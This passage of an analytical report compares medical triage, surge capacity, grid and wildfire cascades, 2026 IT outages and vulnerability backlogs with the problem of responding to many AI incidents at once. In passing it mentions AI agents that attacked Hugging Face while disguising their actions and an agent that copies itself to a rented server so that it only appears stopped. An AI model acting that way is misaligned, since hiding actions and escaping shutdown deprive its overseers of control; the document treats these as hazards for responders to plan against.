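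As casualties arrived faster, the quality of care followed an S-shaped curve, staying nearly level at first and then falling. It began to fall at 4.6 critical patients an hour with the staff and facilities immediately available, or 7.1 an hour with the full disaster plan in operation. The researchers call this limit the hospital's surge capacity. They measure it as a rate of arrival because a count of beds doesn't show how fast the hospital can deal with new patients.

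Sorting errors lowered capacity. The over-triage rate is the share of patients given urgent priority who are not critically injured. At a rate of 50%, capacity fell to 3.8 critical patients an hour, and at 75% it fell to 2.7. Capacity fell less than one might expect from the number of wrongly sorted patients, perhaps because a lightly injured person occupies a trauma team only briefly.

The study suggests that quality declines gradually rather than collapsing suddenly, though it measured access to staff and facilities, not deaths. Because it used a model, it also can't show whether real doctors would panic or find ways to cope. An earlier simulation by Hirshberg and two colleagues, which Frykberg describes, found no benefit from reducing over-triage from 50% to 25%. Both results could be right if over-triage does little harm until a hospital is nearly full. The earlier simulation also showed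 that planners had overestimated the need for surgeons and operating theatres and underestimated the need for resuscitation beds and X-rays.

### Over-triage and deaths in ten bombings

Trauma centres normally accept a lot of over-triage because the opposite mistake, under-triage, can leave a critically injured person waiting. Frykberg says American centres generally regard an over-triage rate of 50% as necessary to avoid missing any critically injured patients. The rate can be much higher. *Trauma team activation for pediatric patients in Denmark* found that between 81% and 95% of the children for whom four hospitals called out a trauma team were not severely injured.

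Frykberg suspected that this caution could kill people in a disaster. He compiled published data on 1,880 survivors, 294 of them critically injured, from ten bombings or groups of bombings between 1969 and 1995. For each bombing or group, he compared the over-triage rate with the share of critically injured survivors who later died. Over-triage ranged from 8% to 80% and deaths among the critically injured from 0% to 37%. The two rose together, with a correlation of 0.92, where 1 is a perfect straight line.

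The data cannot establish Frykberg's conclusion that over-triage can cause deaths. Two of the worst results came from Beirut and from Cu Chi in Vietnam, where the military had to evacuate survivors over long distances. Most of the evacuees were not critically injured (nine of the twelve from Cu Chi), which raised the over-triage rate, and the journey delayed treatment, which probably raised the death rate. Recalculated from Frykberg's percentages without those two places, the correlation between the two rates is still about 0.90, so they don't explain the pattern.

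The small numbers are a more serious weakness. The 1973 bombing of the Old Bailey in London has an over-triage rate of 79% and a death rate of 25%, but those rates come from only 19 people sent for immediate care. Four were critically injured, and one of those four died. The other 15 seem unlikely to have overwhelmed the hospitals of central London. More powerful bombs and collapsing buildings might also have caused both worse injuries and more confused triage.

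### A hundred alerts and twenty places

Over-triage could do harm, depending on how many cases responders can take. Suppose 100 alerts arrive at once, ten are truly urgent, and responders can take 20 immediately. If they mark 20 alerts as urgent, including the right ten, all ten get a place, so the 50% over-triage rate does no harm.

Now suppose that more cautious responders mark 60 alerts as urgent. The right ten are still among them, so nobody has missed anything. But there are only 20 places, and if nothing distinguishes the 60 from one another, the average number of urgent cases that get a place is

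10 × 20 ÷ 60 = 3.3

The other six or seven have to wait, behind cases that could safely have waited themselves.

| How responders sort the 100 alerts | Urgent cases among the first 20, on average |
|---|---|
| They mark 20, including all ten urgent cases | 10 |
| They mark 10, but miss three of the urgent cases | At least 7 |
| They mark 60, including all ten urgent cases | 3.3 |
| They don't sort, and choose 20 at random | 2 |

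Marking 60 alerts as urgent is only slightly better than not sorting at all. Responders who overlook three urgent cases reach twice as many urgent cases as responders who overlook none. Staff at a trauma centre would expect the opposite on a normal day.

The harm depends on how quickly places become free. If each case takes an hour, responders get through the 60 in three rounds, and an urgent case waits an hour on average. That delay may not matter if an agent has stopped, but it could matter a great deal if the agent is deleting patient records. A second check can also help. Frykberg recommends a second triage site between the scene and the hospital. In the example, a second team that picked out the right 20 from the 60 would restore the best result, though the check would take up that team's time.

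This is relevant to Boaz Barak's proposal to let AI monitors raise the alarm at lower thresholds. On an ordinary day, catching every serious failure may justify more false alarms. In a surge, the same threshold could produce so many alarms that responders miss the serious failures, unless they can raise the threshold or add a second check.

### COVID-19 in 558 hospitals

The largest body of evidence comes from the pandemic. In *Association Between Caseload Surge and COVID-19 Survival in 558 U.S. Hospitals*, Kadri, Sun and colleagues (2021) studied the records of 144,116 adults admitted with COVID-19 between March and August 2020. They ranked each hospital's months by a surge index, which is the number of COVID-19 patients, weighted by severity, divided by the number of beds the hospital had before the pandemic. A patient in intensive care counts as two patients, and one who also needs a ventilator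 counts as five.

The researchers then compared the odds that a patient would die or leave for a hospice, after adjusting for differences between patients. The comparison group was the less busy half of all hospital months.

| Rank of the month on the surge index | Odds of death, compared with the less busy half |
|---|---|
| 50th to 75th percentile | 1.11 |
| 75th to 90th | 1.24 |
| 90th to 95th | 1.42 |
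| 95th to 99th | 1.59 |
| Above the 99th | 2.00 |

For a patient with a 15% risk of dying, doubling the odds raises that risk to about 26%. The researchers estimate that 5,868 of the 25,344 deaths, nearly one in four, were potentially attributable to the strain on hospitals, with a likely range of 3,584 to 8,171.

Outcomes were already slightly worse in moderately busy months, and these figures show no obvious point at which they suddenly worsened. The deaths that Kadri attributes to strain were still concentrated in the busiest tenth of hospital months, which had 80% of those deaths but also 54% of the patients.

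Later work mostly agrees. Neupane, Warner and colleagues (2024), in *Association Between Hospital Type and Resilience During COVID-19 Caseload Stress*, studied 223,380 patients in 620 hospitals during the Delta wave of 2021 and attributed about one death in five to strain. Large, advanced hospitals were no more resilient than small ones. 2 Minute Medicine's *COVID-19 caseload stress associated with increased mortality across U.S. hospitals* adds that deaths in this study rose gradually with strain, with no clear threshold. A systematic review, *Measures and Impact of Caseload Surge During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, found that 32 of 39 studies linked surges to more deaths. But the studies measured surges in 37 different ways, so the reviewers could not combine the results into one estimate.

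One dissenting result comes from *Variation in COVID-19 Mortality Across 117 US Hospitals*. The paper suggests that surges cause extra deaths above a threshold, but the link between burden and deaths was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for race and income. Hospitals in poorer areas may have had both more patients and sicker ones. The same problem could affect the larger studies, and Kadri and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured differences remain. For instance, if full hospitals admitted only the sickest people, their death rates would rise even with perfect care. However, Kadri and colleagues also found the link when they looked separately at patients on ordinary wards, in intensive care and on ventilators.

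A smooth average can also hide sudden failures. If each hospital coped well up to some limit and then collapsed, but the limits differed, the average over hundreds of hospitals and whole months would still look like a gentle slope. The studies therefore show that harm increases gradually across a large system, but not whether a single hospital fails suddenly on its worst night.

### Whether unrelated patients suffer too

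The overload argument is about unrelated cases that compete for the same responders, so the effect of a COVID-19 surge on patients with other illnesses is especially relevant. The evidence is mixed. *Outcomes Among Patients Hospitalized With Non–COVID-19 Conditions* applied the surge index to hospitals in Ontario and Alberta and found that COVID-19 patients died more often when hospitals were busier, but patients with five other conditions did not.

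*Association Between the COVID-19 Pandemic and Insurance-Based Disparities in Mortality* reports that deaths after surgery rose more during the first wave in American hospitals with a very heavy COVID-19 burden than in those with a light one. The odds of death were 59% higher for urgent operations and 40% higher for emergency ones, with no clear difference for planned operations. Hospitals can postpone a planned operation or choose healthier patients for it, but they can't do either in an emergency such as a burst appendix.

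*Strain on Scarce Intensive Care Beds Drives Reduced Patient Volumes* found signs in a national study that intensive care units became more selective during the pandemic. They admitted fewer patients without COVID-19, and those patients had fewer other illnesses, yet a slightly larger share of them died. A hospital's death rate can therefore understate the harm, because it leaves out people who never got a bed. Statistics on AI incidents could mislead in the same way if they covered only the cases investigators had time to open.

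### How far the comparison holds for AI incidents

START works because breathing, a pulse and the ability to follow a command are quick to check and hard to fake. AI incidents have no such reliable signs. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face disguised their actions, and when OpenAI's responders let the June test continue, they in effect under-triaged it, treating a critical case as one that could wait. Frykberg found that almost none of the published bombings had a reported case of under-triage, so even his data may be too optimistic a guide to sorting AI incidents. Unlike a wound, a neglected AI failure might also spread to other people.

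The surges in these studies also had a shared cause. Each hospital was treating hundreds of people with the same disease, and doctors got better at treating it, so death rates fell between March and August 2020 even in the busiest hospitals. People responding to forty unrelated AI failures would learn less from each one that they could apply to the next. Each problem would also be unfamiliar, and responders would have fewer established procedures than surgeons have.

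The main difference in the other direction is that people can pause software. If operators can safely switch off eight of the ten urgent systems in the earlier example, only two cases still need one of the 20 places at once, and even responders who mark 60 alerts as urgent will do limited harm. There seems to be no accepted equivalent of START for AI, but a rough version could use this possibility by asking three questions in order:

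1. Is the system, or any copy of it, still running? If not, the case is "delayed".
2. Can its operator switch it off without endangering anyone? If so, switch it off, confirm that it has stopped, and treat the case as "delayed".
3. Could it do serious harm before a specialist is free? If so, the case is "immediate".

The first question is the hardest to answer reliably, because an agent that has copied itself to a rented server may appear to have stopped. Responders would need to check for copies before relying on the answer, which could take far longer than feeling for a pulse.

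The expectant category is the most painful triage category in medicine, but it might be the easiest to accept with AI. An overstretched company could delete a misbehaving agent, restore its data from a backup and never find out what went wrong. No one has to die when this happens, but the deleted records might have been the only evidence that thirty other companies' agents had the same fault.

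## Whether failures left waiting stay small

If AI incidents neither grow nor cause others while they wait, a backlog causes delays and costs money but shrinks whenever responders have spare capacity. If they do grow or cause others, a large enough backlog will keep growing even when the original failures alone are well within the responders' capacity.

### The size at which a backlog keeps growing

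The ten teams in the earlier queueing example can finish 2 incidents a day and receive 1.6. If each waiting incident causes 0.02 new ones a day, they fall further and further behind once more than 20 are waiting. With B incidents waiting, the backlog changes each day by

1.6 + 0.02 × B − 2

This is zero at the threshold of 20 incidents. In general,

threshold = spare capacity ÷ growth rate

where spare capacity is capacity minus ordinary arrivals, and the growth rate is the number of new incidents that each waiting one causes per day.

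The gap between the backlog and the threshold widens by about 2% a day, whether the backlog starts above or below the threshold. A backlog that starts just below it therefore takes a very long time to clear.

| Starting backlog | Time to clear if waiting incidents cause no others | Time to clear if each causes 0.02 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13 days | 14 days |
| 10 | 25 days | 35 days |
| 15 | 38 days | 69 days |
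| 19 | 48 days | 150 days |
| 25 | 63 days | Never; it reaches 50 after about 90 days |

These figures are based on a steady flow of failures. In practice, a few quiet weeks could bring a backlog of 25 back under control, and a few busy ones could make a backlog of 15 grow out of control.

Chance alone would rarely bring these teams to the threshold. Under the Erlang C assumptions, and before any growth, they would have 20 or more cases waiting about 0.5% of the time. But the threshold falls as the teams get busier. At 95% utilisation, spare capacity is only 0.1 incidents a day and the threshold is 5. Such teams would have an average backlog of 16 even without any growth, so they would lose control in normal operation.

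A surge is just as dangerous, because it can push the backlog past the threshold. With one ordinary incident a day, the threshold is 50 waiting cases, and the bad update in the earlier example leaves about 90. The teams would clear these in three months if there were no growth, but with growth of 0.02 a day they never clear them.

An average growth rate can hide large differences between incidents. If nine in ten cause no new incidents while they wait and the tenth causes 0.2 a day, the average is still 0.02. But the backlog will barely grow if responders can recognise that tenth and deal with it first. Nobody seems to have measured either figure for AI incidents, so evidence on whether such growth happens has to come from other fields.

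### Fires that start separately

Wildfires are probably the closest comparison, because many can start independently and all compete for the same crews. In mid-August 2020, dry lightning ignited several hundred fires in northern and central California within a few days. A fire in the mountains near Santa Cruz did not cause one in Mendocino, far to the north. Although the fires had a common cause in the lightning, crews had to put out each one separately.

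Fire agencies depend on getting to fires early. Cal Fire, California's fire agency, aims to hold 95% of fires to ten acres or less. The US Forest Service has long reported that it stops about 98% of fires in the first response. It said in 2015 that 1–2% of fires accounted for 30% or more of its annual firefighting costs.

A small rise in escapes can therefore create a lot of work. Suppose that a fire caught early takes one crew one day and a fire that escapes takes 50 crew-days. If two fires in a hundred escape, the total is 198 crew-days. If crews are short and ten escape, the total is 590, although no more fires have started. In the queueing model, this means that handling time grows with waiting, which has much the same effect as new arrivals.

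The August Complex began as 38 separate lightning fires in and around the Mendocino National Forest. Many of them merged, and the complex became the first fire in California's modern records to burn more than a million acres. Each merger reduced the number of fires, so a count of open incidents would have fallen while the situation got worse.

California asked other states for hundreds of fire engines, and many of the requests went unfilled for days. American dispatchers record requests for crews and equipment that they cannot fill, and these records show when demand has exceeded the national supply. They are weaker evidence that the shortage made fires larger, because heat and wind both enlarge fires and increase requests, and a commander who knows that no crews are left may not ask for any. The August fires were also exceptionally hard to fight, and some would have escaped control even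 with a full response.

### Alarms that stopped, and alarms that never stopped

On 14 August 2003, a blackout hit an area of the United States and Canada with about 50 million people. It interrupted 61,800 megawatts of demand, and some places had no power for two days, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003).

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces the blackout to FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio. At 2:14 pm, the alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room stopped working. The operators did not know this for more than an hour, and they took the absence of alarms as a sign that the grid was healthy. Between 3:05 and 3:41, three major transmission lines touched overgrown trees and switched off. Each loss pushed more current onto the remaining lines. Neighbouring grid operators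 telephoned with worrying readings, but FirstEnergy's staff didn't grasp how serious the situation was.

Smaller lines then began to fail, and shortly before 4:06 another major line, Sammis–Star, failed. The failure then spread across the region in minutes, too quickly for anyone to decide what to do. The investigators concluded that cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before Sammis–Star failed could have prevented the wider blackout. That is less than 3% of the demand eventually lost.

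Here the growth rate was low for an hour and then rose abruptly, because each failure increased the strain on whatever was still working. A threshold calculated from the first half-hour would have been far too optimistic.

Besides the broken alarm, the task force's causes included operator error, poor line maintenance and a shortage of the reactive power that keeps the voltage up, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Task force* (2004). *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, the body that oversees the reliability of North America's grid, attributes the blackout to what people and organisations decided or failed to do, and expressly rejects "the alarm processor failed" as an explanation. The operators had time to act but did not know that they needed to, so more staff watching the same screens, with no alarms showing, might have made no difference.

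The operators at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, had the opposite problem. On the morning of 24 July 1994, a lightning storm upset several processes at the plant. One valve stayed shut while the control system showed it as open, and liquid built up behind it. About five hours after the storm, the plant exploded. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that two operators faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. The system had over-triaged, marking most of its alarms as high priority, so the markings did little to help the operators choose between them.

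The 275 alarms at Milford Haven resulted largely from one disturbance that nobody had understood in time. A growing incident can therefore use up the attention needed to diagnose it, even if nothing else goes wrong.

### CrowdStrike and the slow part of recovery

SecurityInfoWatch's *Global chaos* (2024) reports that on the first day of the CrowdStrike outage in July 2024, the company's chief executive said it had already deployed a fix. CrowdStrike had withdrawn the faulty update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that the update had reached 8.5 million machines by then. Many of these crashed each time they started and could not download the fix, so somebody had to start each one in recovery mode and delete a file.

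Repairing 8.5 million machines at 15 minutes each would take more than 250,000 eight-hour days, but most were working again within a week. The instructions were simple enough for ordinary IT staff, and thousands of organisations could follow them at the same time. Machines also stopped breaking once the update was withdrawn.

The consequences kept growing in some places. CBS News' *What to know as Microsoft clients hit by massive global outages* describes a Boston hospital that cancelled all non-urgent surgery and visits because staff could not access patients' records. Airlines had planes and crews in the wrong cities. United expected to be nearly back to normal the next day, but Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Its chief executive said its crew-tracking software could not keep up with the number of changes. By then Delta had repaired the original fault on many of its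 machines but was struggling with the backlog.

### Microsoft's servers in November 2026

An even clearer case came on 12 November 2026, when Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft services failed around the world. Information Age obtained the company's preliminary report, and its article *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026) describes three problems. A July update, meant to fix an earlier problem, had left a hidden bug in the gateway servers that direct traffic. A fault in Teams then made the system move Teams traffic onto the gateway that also carried email. Nearly 14% of that gateway's capacity was already out of service because of an unrelated problem the day before. Microsoft said this lost capacity had no effect on its own.

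Together they overloaded some servers, which stopped responding. As designed, the network sent their traffic to healthy servers, which then became more likely to fail in the same way. With 14% of capacity missing, each remaining server has to carry about 16% more traffic, and with half missing, the load doubles. In less than two hours, most of the gateway was down.

Restarting servers did not help much, because those that came back stopped responding as soon as they received traffic. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) describes how engineers had to take each server out of service, restart it, patch it, restart it again and return it to the pool. They worked through the servers in groups and declared the incident over about 36 hours after the first urgent alert.

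This closely resembles the model's threshold. The gateway had handled ordinary traffic for three months despite the bug, until a temporary disturbance pushed it into a state it could not leave without help. But delayed email, unlike a failing server, can wait safely in a queue. Microsoft doubled how long its email service would keep trying to deliver messages, from 24 hours to 48, and found no business messages permanently lost.

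### The other outages that week, and the rush to patch

Several other large organisations had outages within days of Microsoft's, and a theory soon spread that the outages shared a cause. AI tools had been finding many software flaws, and organisations were hurrying to install the fixes. Mother Jones reports that Senator Mark Warner said the pressure to patch everything at once was straining systems not built for it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, reported that banks and the National Security Agency held a similar view.

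The causes that the organisations or officials have given since then fit this theory only in part.

| Organisation and date | Stated cause | A rushed fix for a flaw found with AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 12 November | A July fix with a hidden bug, then redirected traffic | No; Microsoft released the fix over several weeks in the summer |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), 13 November | A badly configured new router | No; part of a long-planned upgrade |
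| Workday, 13 November | A test of its disaster-recovery site | No |
| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | A software bug in its own hardware systems | Not established |
| Apple, 17 November | A faulty internal update | Not established |
| National Security Agency (NSA), 17 November | Urgent patching of PHP, a programming language | Yes, according to the Director of National Intelligence |

The NSA is the only clear case. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* quotes the intelligence director, Jay Clayton, as saying that some systems, including at the NSA, had failed to restart after PHP patches. The agency cited scheduled routine maintenance. After the network was running again, the NSA kept staggering its employees' arrival times because of fears that the network could not handle everyone signing on at once. A backlog of people, like Microsoft's backlog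 of traffic, can overload a repaired system.

Of the other failures, the FAA's is the best explained. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that it affected 17 of the agency's 22 en route control centres. Officials stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours. On 1 December, the FAA's head told Congress that a technician from the contractor L3Harris had tried and failed to install a router in Arkansas in October. He returned on 13 November and forced the installation through, unaware of a fault in the fibre-optic line, and the router then flooded the network with signals. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* describes this as a preliminary finding. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, but the transportation secretary says the two can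 work together.

A review by Cisco, which made the overwhelmed routers, concluded that L3Harris had prolonged the failure by being slow to notice the instability, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*. A similar router upgrade disrupted American air traffic in 2009, when a system meant to warn engineers of overloaded routers had failed, like the alarms in Ohio.

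Patching for AI-found flaws therefore explains one of the six outages and might yet explain two more. Experts quoted in ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* found the patching theory plausible, though one complained that nobody had given a full explanation. Independent findings may be slow to arrive. Hanson (2026) points out in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* that the federal board that used to review major cyber incidents has had no members since January 2025, so the affected organisations have largely investigated themselves.

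### When a repair causes the next incident

The evidence is much stronger for the broader claim that five of the six outages began with work meant to maintain, test or improve a system. In Workday's case, systems at its recovery site unexpectedly connected to live databases during the test, and the company shut customers out while it checked the data, according to Hindustan Times' *Behind the week of US tech outages*.

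A response can create incidents of its own, and this affects the threshold. Suppose that one repair in ten causes a new incident. The ten teams' 1.6 incidents a day become

1.6 ÷ (1 − 0.1) = 1.78

Utilisation rises from 80% to 89%, and the threshold falls from 20 waiting cases to 11.

Hurrying may not help either. If the teams skip some checks, they might finish 2.2 incidents a day instead of 2, but if one repair in five now causes a new incident, arrivals rise to 2 a day and utilisation to 91%. The teams are then working 10% faster with slightly less slack than before. This suggests that a team under pressure should cut paperwork before it cuts testing. It is not a reason for a bank to delay its security updates, because leaving flaws unpatched is dangerous too.

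### How unusual the week was

The number of large outages that week was less remarkable than it seemed. Downdetector, a website that collects complaints about services not working, counts an outage as large if more than 50,000 Americans report problems with one company in a day. *‘The whole internet screams at once’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Downdetector normally records slightly more than one large outage a week, and that it recorded four that week. Downdetector's research chief called the timing "a bit of a coincidence" and said nothing really linked the outages.

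The Poisson formula gives some support to that view. If large outages arrive independently at an average of 1.1 a week, four or more should fall in the same week about once in 39 weeks. Downdetector had recorded two busier weeks in the previous year, one of them Christmas week, which is somewhat more clustering than chance would produce. By another measure, the week did include the worst day of the year, 17 November, when Downdetector flagged problems at 67 American services, compared with 16 on a typical day.

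Rob Karas, an official at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, said on 18 November that network outages that week were "up a little bit" from the previous 52 weeks, but not significantly (MeriTalk, 2026). He gave no figures or method, so it is hard to know how small a rise he could have detected. *The Internet Brief #2* (João, 2026) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Cloudflare all had major outages within a month of one another in autumn 2025.

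The week stood out because of the kind of service that failed. People could not open their email, board a plane or reach their money, so they complained to Downdetector about four times as often as usual. A cluster of AI incidents could look equally alarming for the same reason. Responders might waste days looking for a single cause if they assumed there was one, but assuming coincidence at the NSA would have meant missing a real connection with patching elsewhere.

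### What could happen to AI systems that share nothing

Unrelated failures can each grow while they wait for a response, as wildfires do. In the earlier example, the laboratory's copied agent and the faulty software library could both do more damage over time, whether or not any other AI system was failing. They are linked only by the shortage of responders, which leaves each incident unattended for longer. The overload argument depends on this mechanism, and fires show that it can have a large effect when early attention greatly reduces the final size.

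Repairs can also cause new incidents, which add to the backlog. An engineer who rolls a hospital's scheduling agent back to an earlier version may restore an old fault or break the agent's link to the pharmacy. Such mistakes are more likely when the engineer is tired, possibly from working on an unrelated case at a freight company.

The cascades at FirstEnergy and Microsoft depended on a shared load, so they apply less directly to unrelated AI failures. Two agents with no common software could still share a load through the people who use them. If a bank switches off its customer-service agent, its customers will telephone. If three hospitals suspend their booking agents, patients may turn to a fourth hospital, whose agent then has to handle far more requests than its developers tested it with. But requests move from one organisation's agent to another's only when the organisations are similar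 and in the same market, so a failure at a bank will not add to a hospital's load.

Unlike the other problems, alarm problems lie with the responders. One security firm might watch the agents of a hundred unconnected clients from a single control room. A flood of alarms from one client could hide a serious failure at another that sets off few alarms, and a broken monitor could make all hundred clients' agents seem to be working normally.

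Many AI failures would stop growing once somebody switched the system off, as with the bank's refund agent in the same example. If operators could reliably stop four-fifths of the waiting systems, and those systems then caused no further incidents, the average growth rate in the model would fall from 0.02 to 0.004 a day. The ten teams could then have up to 100 cases waiting, instead of 20, before the backlog began to grow.

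## Whether specialist capacity can grow in time

The calculations so far have mostly kept the number of response teams fixed. In a real emergency, organisations hire contractors, borrow staff and ask people to work weekends. If they can do this fast enough, a surge of incidents need not lead to saturation. Cyber incident response is a useful test case because its responders do similar work to the people who investigate AI failures, and are sometimes the same people, and because they have already faced several overlapping emergencies.

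### Earlier overloads

In December 2020, investigators learned that Russian spies had hidden malicious code in an update to network-management software from the American company SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers received the update, and the spies then broke into roughly 100 companies and nine federal agencies. Specialists were still tracing those intrusions on 2 March 2021, when Microsoft released emergency fixes for four flaws in Exchange, its email server. Attackers had already used the flaws to break into tens of thousands of organisations, many of them small businesses and local governments with no security staff.

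The Exchange fixes did not remove intruders who were already inside, so somebody had to search each victim's server for hidden ways back in. In mid-March, Microsoft released a one-click tool that temporarily protected a server, and a week later it reported that 92% of vulnerable servers had either the fix or some protection. The search for intruders went more slowly, and in April the FBI obtained a court order and removed the attackers' access to hundreds of American servers whose owners had not done so.

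Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, followed in December 2021. Log4j is a free component that many Java programs use to keep records of their activity. According to *Le manque de personnel et de financement explique la récente secousse* (2026), a handful of volunteers maintained it in their free time. They had to publish three further fixes before the end of the month because the earlier ones left problems. Finding every copy of Log4j took far more work. The Cyber Safety Review Board, the federal body whose seats are now vacant, reported in 2022 that one US government department had spent 33,000 hours on its response, more than 16 years of full-time work for one person. The board also found fewer successful attacks than many experts had predicted.

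A slower overload began in February 2024 at the US National Vulnerability Database, which NIST runs. Each publicly known software flaw gets a reference number, called a CVE, and NIST's analysts add details such as its severity and the products it affects. That month, the analysts nearly stopped adding these details. NIST brought in a contractor and hoped to clear the backlog by the end of September 2024, but missed that date. By spring 2025, the analysts had returned to their old speed, but the backlog was still growing because submissions had risen by about a third during 2024.

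NIST took about a year to recover its old capacity, which by then was too small. It then narrowed its work. In April 2025 it set aside flaws from before 2018, and a year later it limited detailed analysis to priority cases, such as flaws that attackers were already using and flaws in software the federal government relies on.

### The week of 17 to 22 October 2026

The computer scientist Vaishnavi Sundararajan dates the first emergency of that week to 17 October, when a researcher reported weak private keys behind certificates from eMudhra, an Indian company. Browsers use such certificates to check that a website is genuine. Hindustan Times dates the warning to 20 October and says it listed eight keys. Each should have been 116 digits long, but none had more than three, and one was the number 4. The major browsers could block the keys centrally, but many Linux systems needed a software update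 and some Mac tools needed a manual fix.

The largest emergency concerned PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. Researchers had found two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger take over a web server. PHP's developers planned to release a fix on 22 October, but news of the flaws got out first. Fastly's *PHP2Shell* combines the PHP Foundation's account with the company's own records of web traffic:

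| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' reference numbers spread online without technical details. |
| 20 October, 19:30 | PHP's developers announce that they will release the fix a day early. |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif, a security company that had found the flaws, publishes a video of a working attack by mistake. |
| 21 October, 03:59 | Fastly sees the first request from a tool named after the flaws. |
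| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard, another security company, publishes software that already contains the fix. |
| 21 October, 14:00 | The scheduled time of the official release. |

Governments advised organisations to take vulnerable systems offline until they had the fix. Japan's Finance Ministry, the Port of Rotterdam and the Wikimedia Foundation, which operates Wikipedia, shut down services as a precaution, according to The Indian Express' *Who keeps the internet running*. Australia's cyber agency took down the website carrying its own guidance, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*.

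On the same day, attackers compromised a version of LiteLLM, an open-source tool that connects programs to AI models. That version was quarantined within a few hours. By 22 October, GitLab, a platform for writing software, had announced a fix for a flaw that affected 12 years of its releases, and rated the flaw ten out of ten for severity. Oracle had fixed a similar flaw in the Java programming language and rated that flaw 9.1.

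### Whether these emergencies were independent

None of these faults caused another, and each needed its own repair. A company that used all five products had to make five separate repairs. In that respect, the week resembled the surge of unconnected failures that the overload argument describes.

The discoveries were more closely related than the faults. Xataka's *Los fallos críticos de PHP acaban de hacerse públicos* explains that Calif reported its PHP findings on 11 August and that OpenAI independently found the same underlying cause. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, began investigating on 19 August and reported its results five days later. AI played an important role in several of these investigations. The weakness had been in PHP for more than a decade, so the near-simultaneous discoveries probably had a shared cause, and better AI tools are the obvious candidate. A person still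 had to choose where to look, and Calif's researchers built on a similar bug from 2004.

The evidence is thinner for the other emergencies. eMudhra said only that the researcher had "possibly" used AI to find its weak keys. According to Hindustan Times, AI probably helped uncover the GitLab and Java flaws too. The LiteLLM incident was an attack, not the discovery of an old flaw, so better searching does not explain it.

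A shared cause of this kind raises the average number of emergencies but doesn't make them fall in any particular week. Suppose, for illustration, that serious emergencies arrive independently at an average of six a year. Four or more would fall in the same week about once in 2,900 years. If AI quadruples the average to 24 a year and the emergencies are otherwise independent, such a week would be nearly 200 times as likely, coming about once in 15 years.

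A higher rate of discovery and some bad luck may therefore be enough to explain the October week, without any hidden link between PHP and GitLab. This is awkward for responders, because the emergencies become more frequent for a shared reason but each still needs its own repair.

### A hundred thousand published flaws

The October emergencies came on top of a much larger routine load. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck's count of flaws published in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November. The tracking site CVE.ICU had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025.

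The number of CVEs grew faster than forecast. In February, FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, gave a median forecast of about 59,000 CVEs for the year, though its range of likely outcomes extended to nearly 118,000, according to Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026). By June, FIRST expected about 66,000. A manager who had hired for the June figure would already have been short by a third in mid-November.

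VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the increase in reported flaws to AI-assisted searching. VulnCheck credits the best-known such project, Anthropic's Glasswing, with only 442 flaws, or about 0.5% of the year's total. According to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026), two organisations had also expanded their cataloguing and added old entries, which inflated the count.

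Software companies released far more fixes as a result. Microsoft fixed 622 flaws in its July release, then a record, according to *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026). It fixed more than a thousand in November and even more in October, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026).

However, VulnCheck says attackers use only about 1.4% of published flaws. From 1 January to 13 November 2026, it added 1,363 flaws to its list of exploited ones, or about four a day, compared with 316 newly published each day. No organisation runs all the affected products, so a bank that could reliably pick out the flaws that mattered to it would have far fewer than 316 a day to deal with.

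It is less clear whether the urgent part of the work has grown. FIRST's researchers said in June that the patching burden stays flat if defenders concentrate on flaws that attackers are using or soon will use. They also said that the share of such flaws had held steady, but a steady share of twice as many flaws means twice as many urgent ones. Trend Micro's *making sense of the vulnpocalypse* (2026) reports that the share of flaws rated "critical" has roughly halved as the total has grown, which is some reassurance. But Kovacs (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's researchers found that flaws discovered by AI are more likely to let an attacker run code remotely.

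Counts of exploited flaws are also inconclusive. CyberScoop reports that VulnCheck counted 422 for 2025, about a third of the 2026 figure. The 2025 figure covers only flaws published that year, while the 2026 figure counts additions to a list and may include older flaws, so the true increase could be much smaller.

Defenders do have less time. The median delay between a flaw's publication and its first use in an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Attackers first tried to exploit a flaw in one controller for supermarket refrigerators an hour and 40 minutes after it was published. Like NIST, CISA responded to the large number of flaws partly by requiring less. In June, it dropped its fixed deadlines for repairs and told federal agencies to start with flaws that attackers were using and machines that anyone could reach over the internet.

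### How much harm the PHP flaws did

PHP's fix came out on 21 October. According to Censys, an internet-scanning company cited in Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026), about 4.3 million PHP services were upgraded on each of the next two days, but the pace then fell sharply. After nearly a week, 11.2 million services had a fixed version, 32.5 million did not, and the versions of more than 60 million were unknown.

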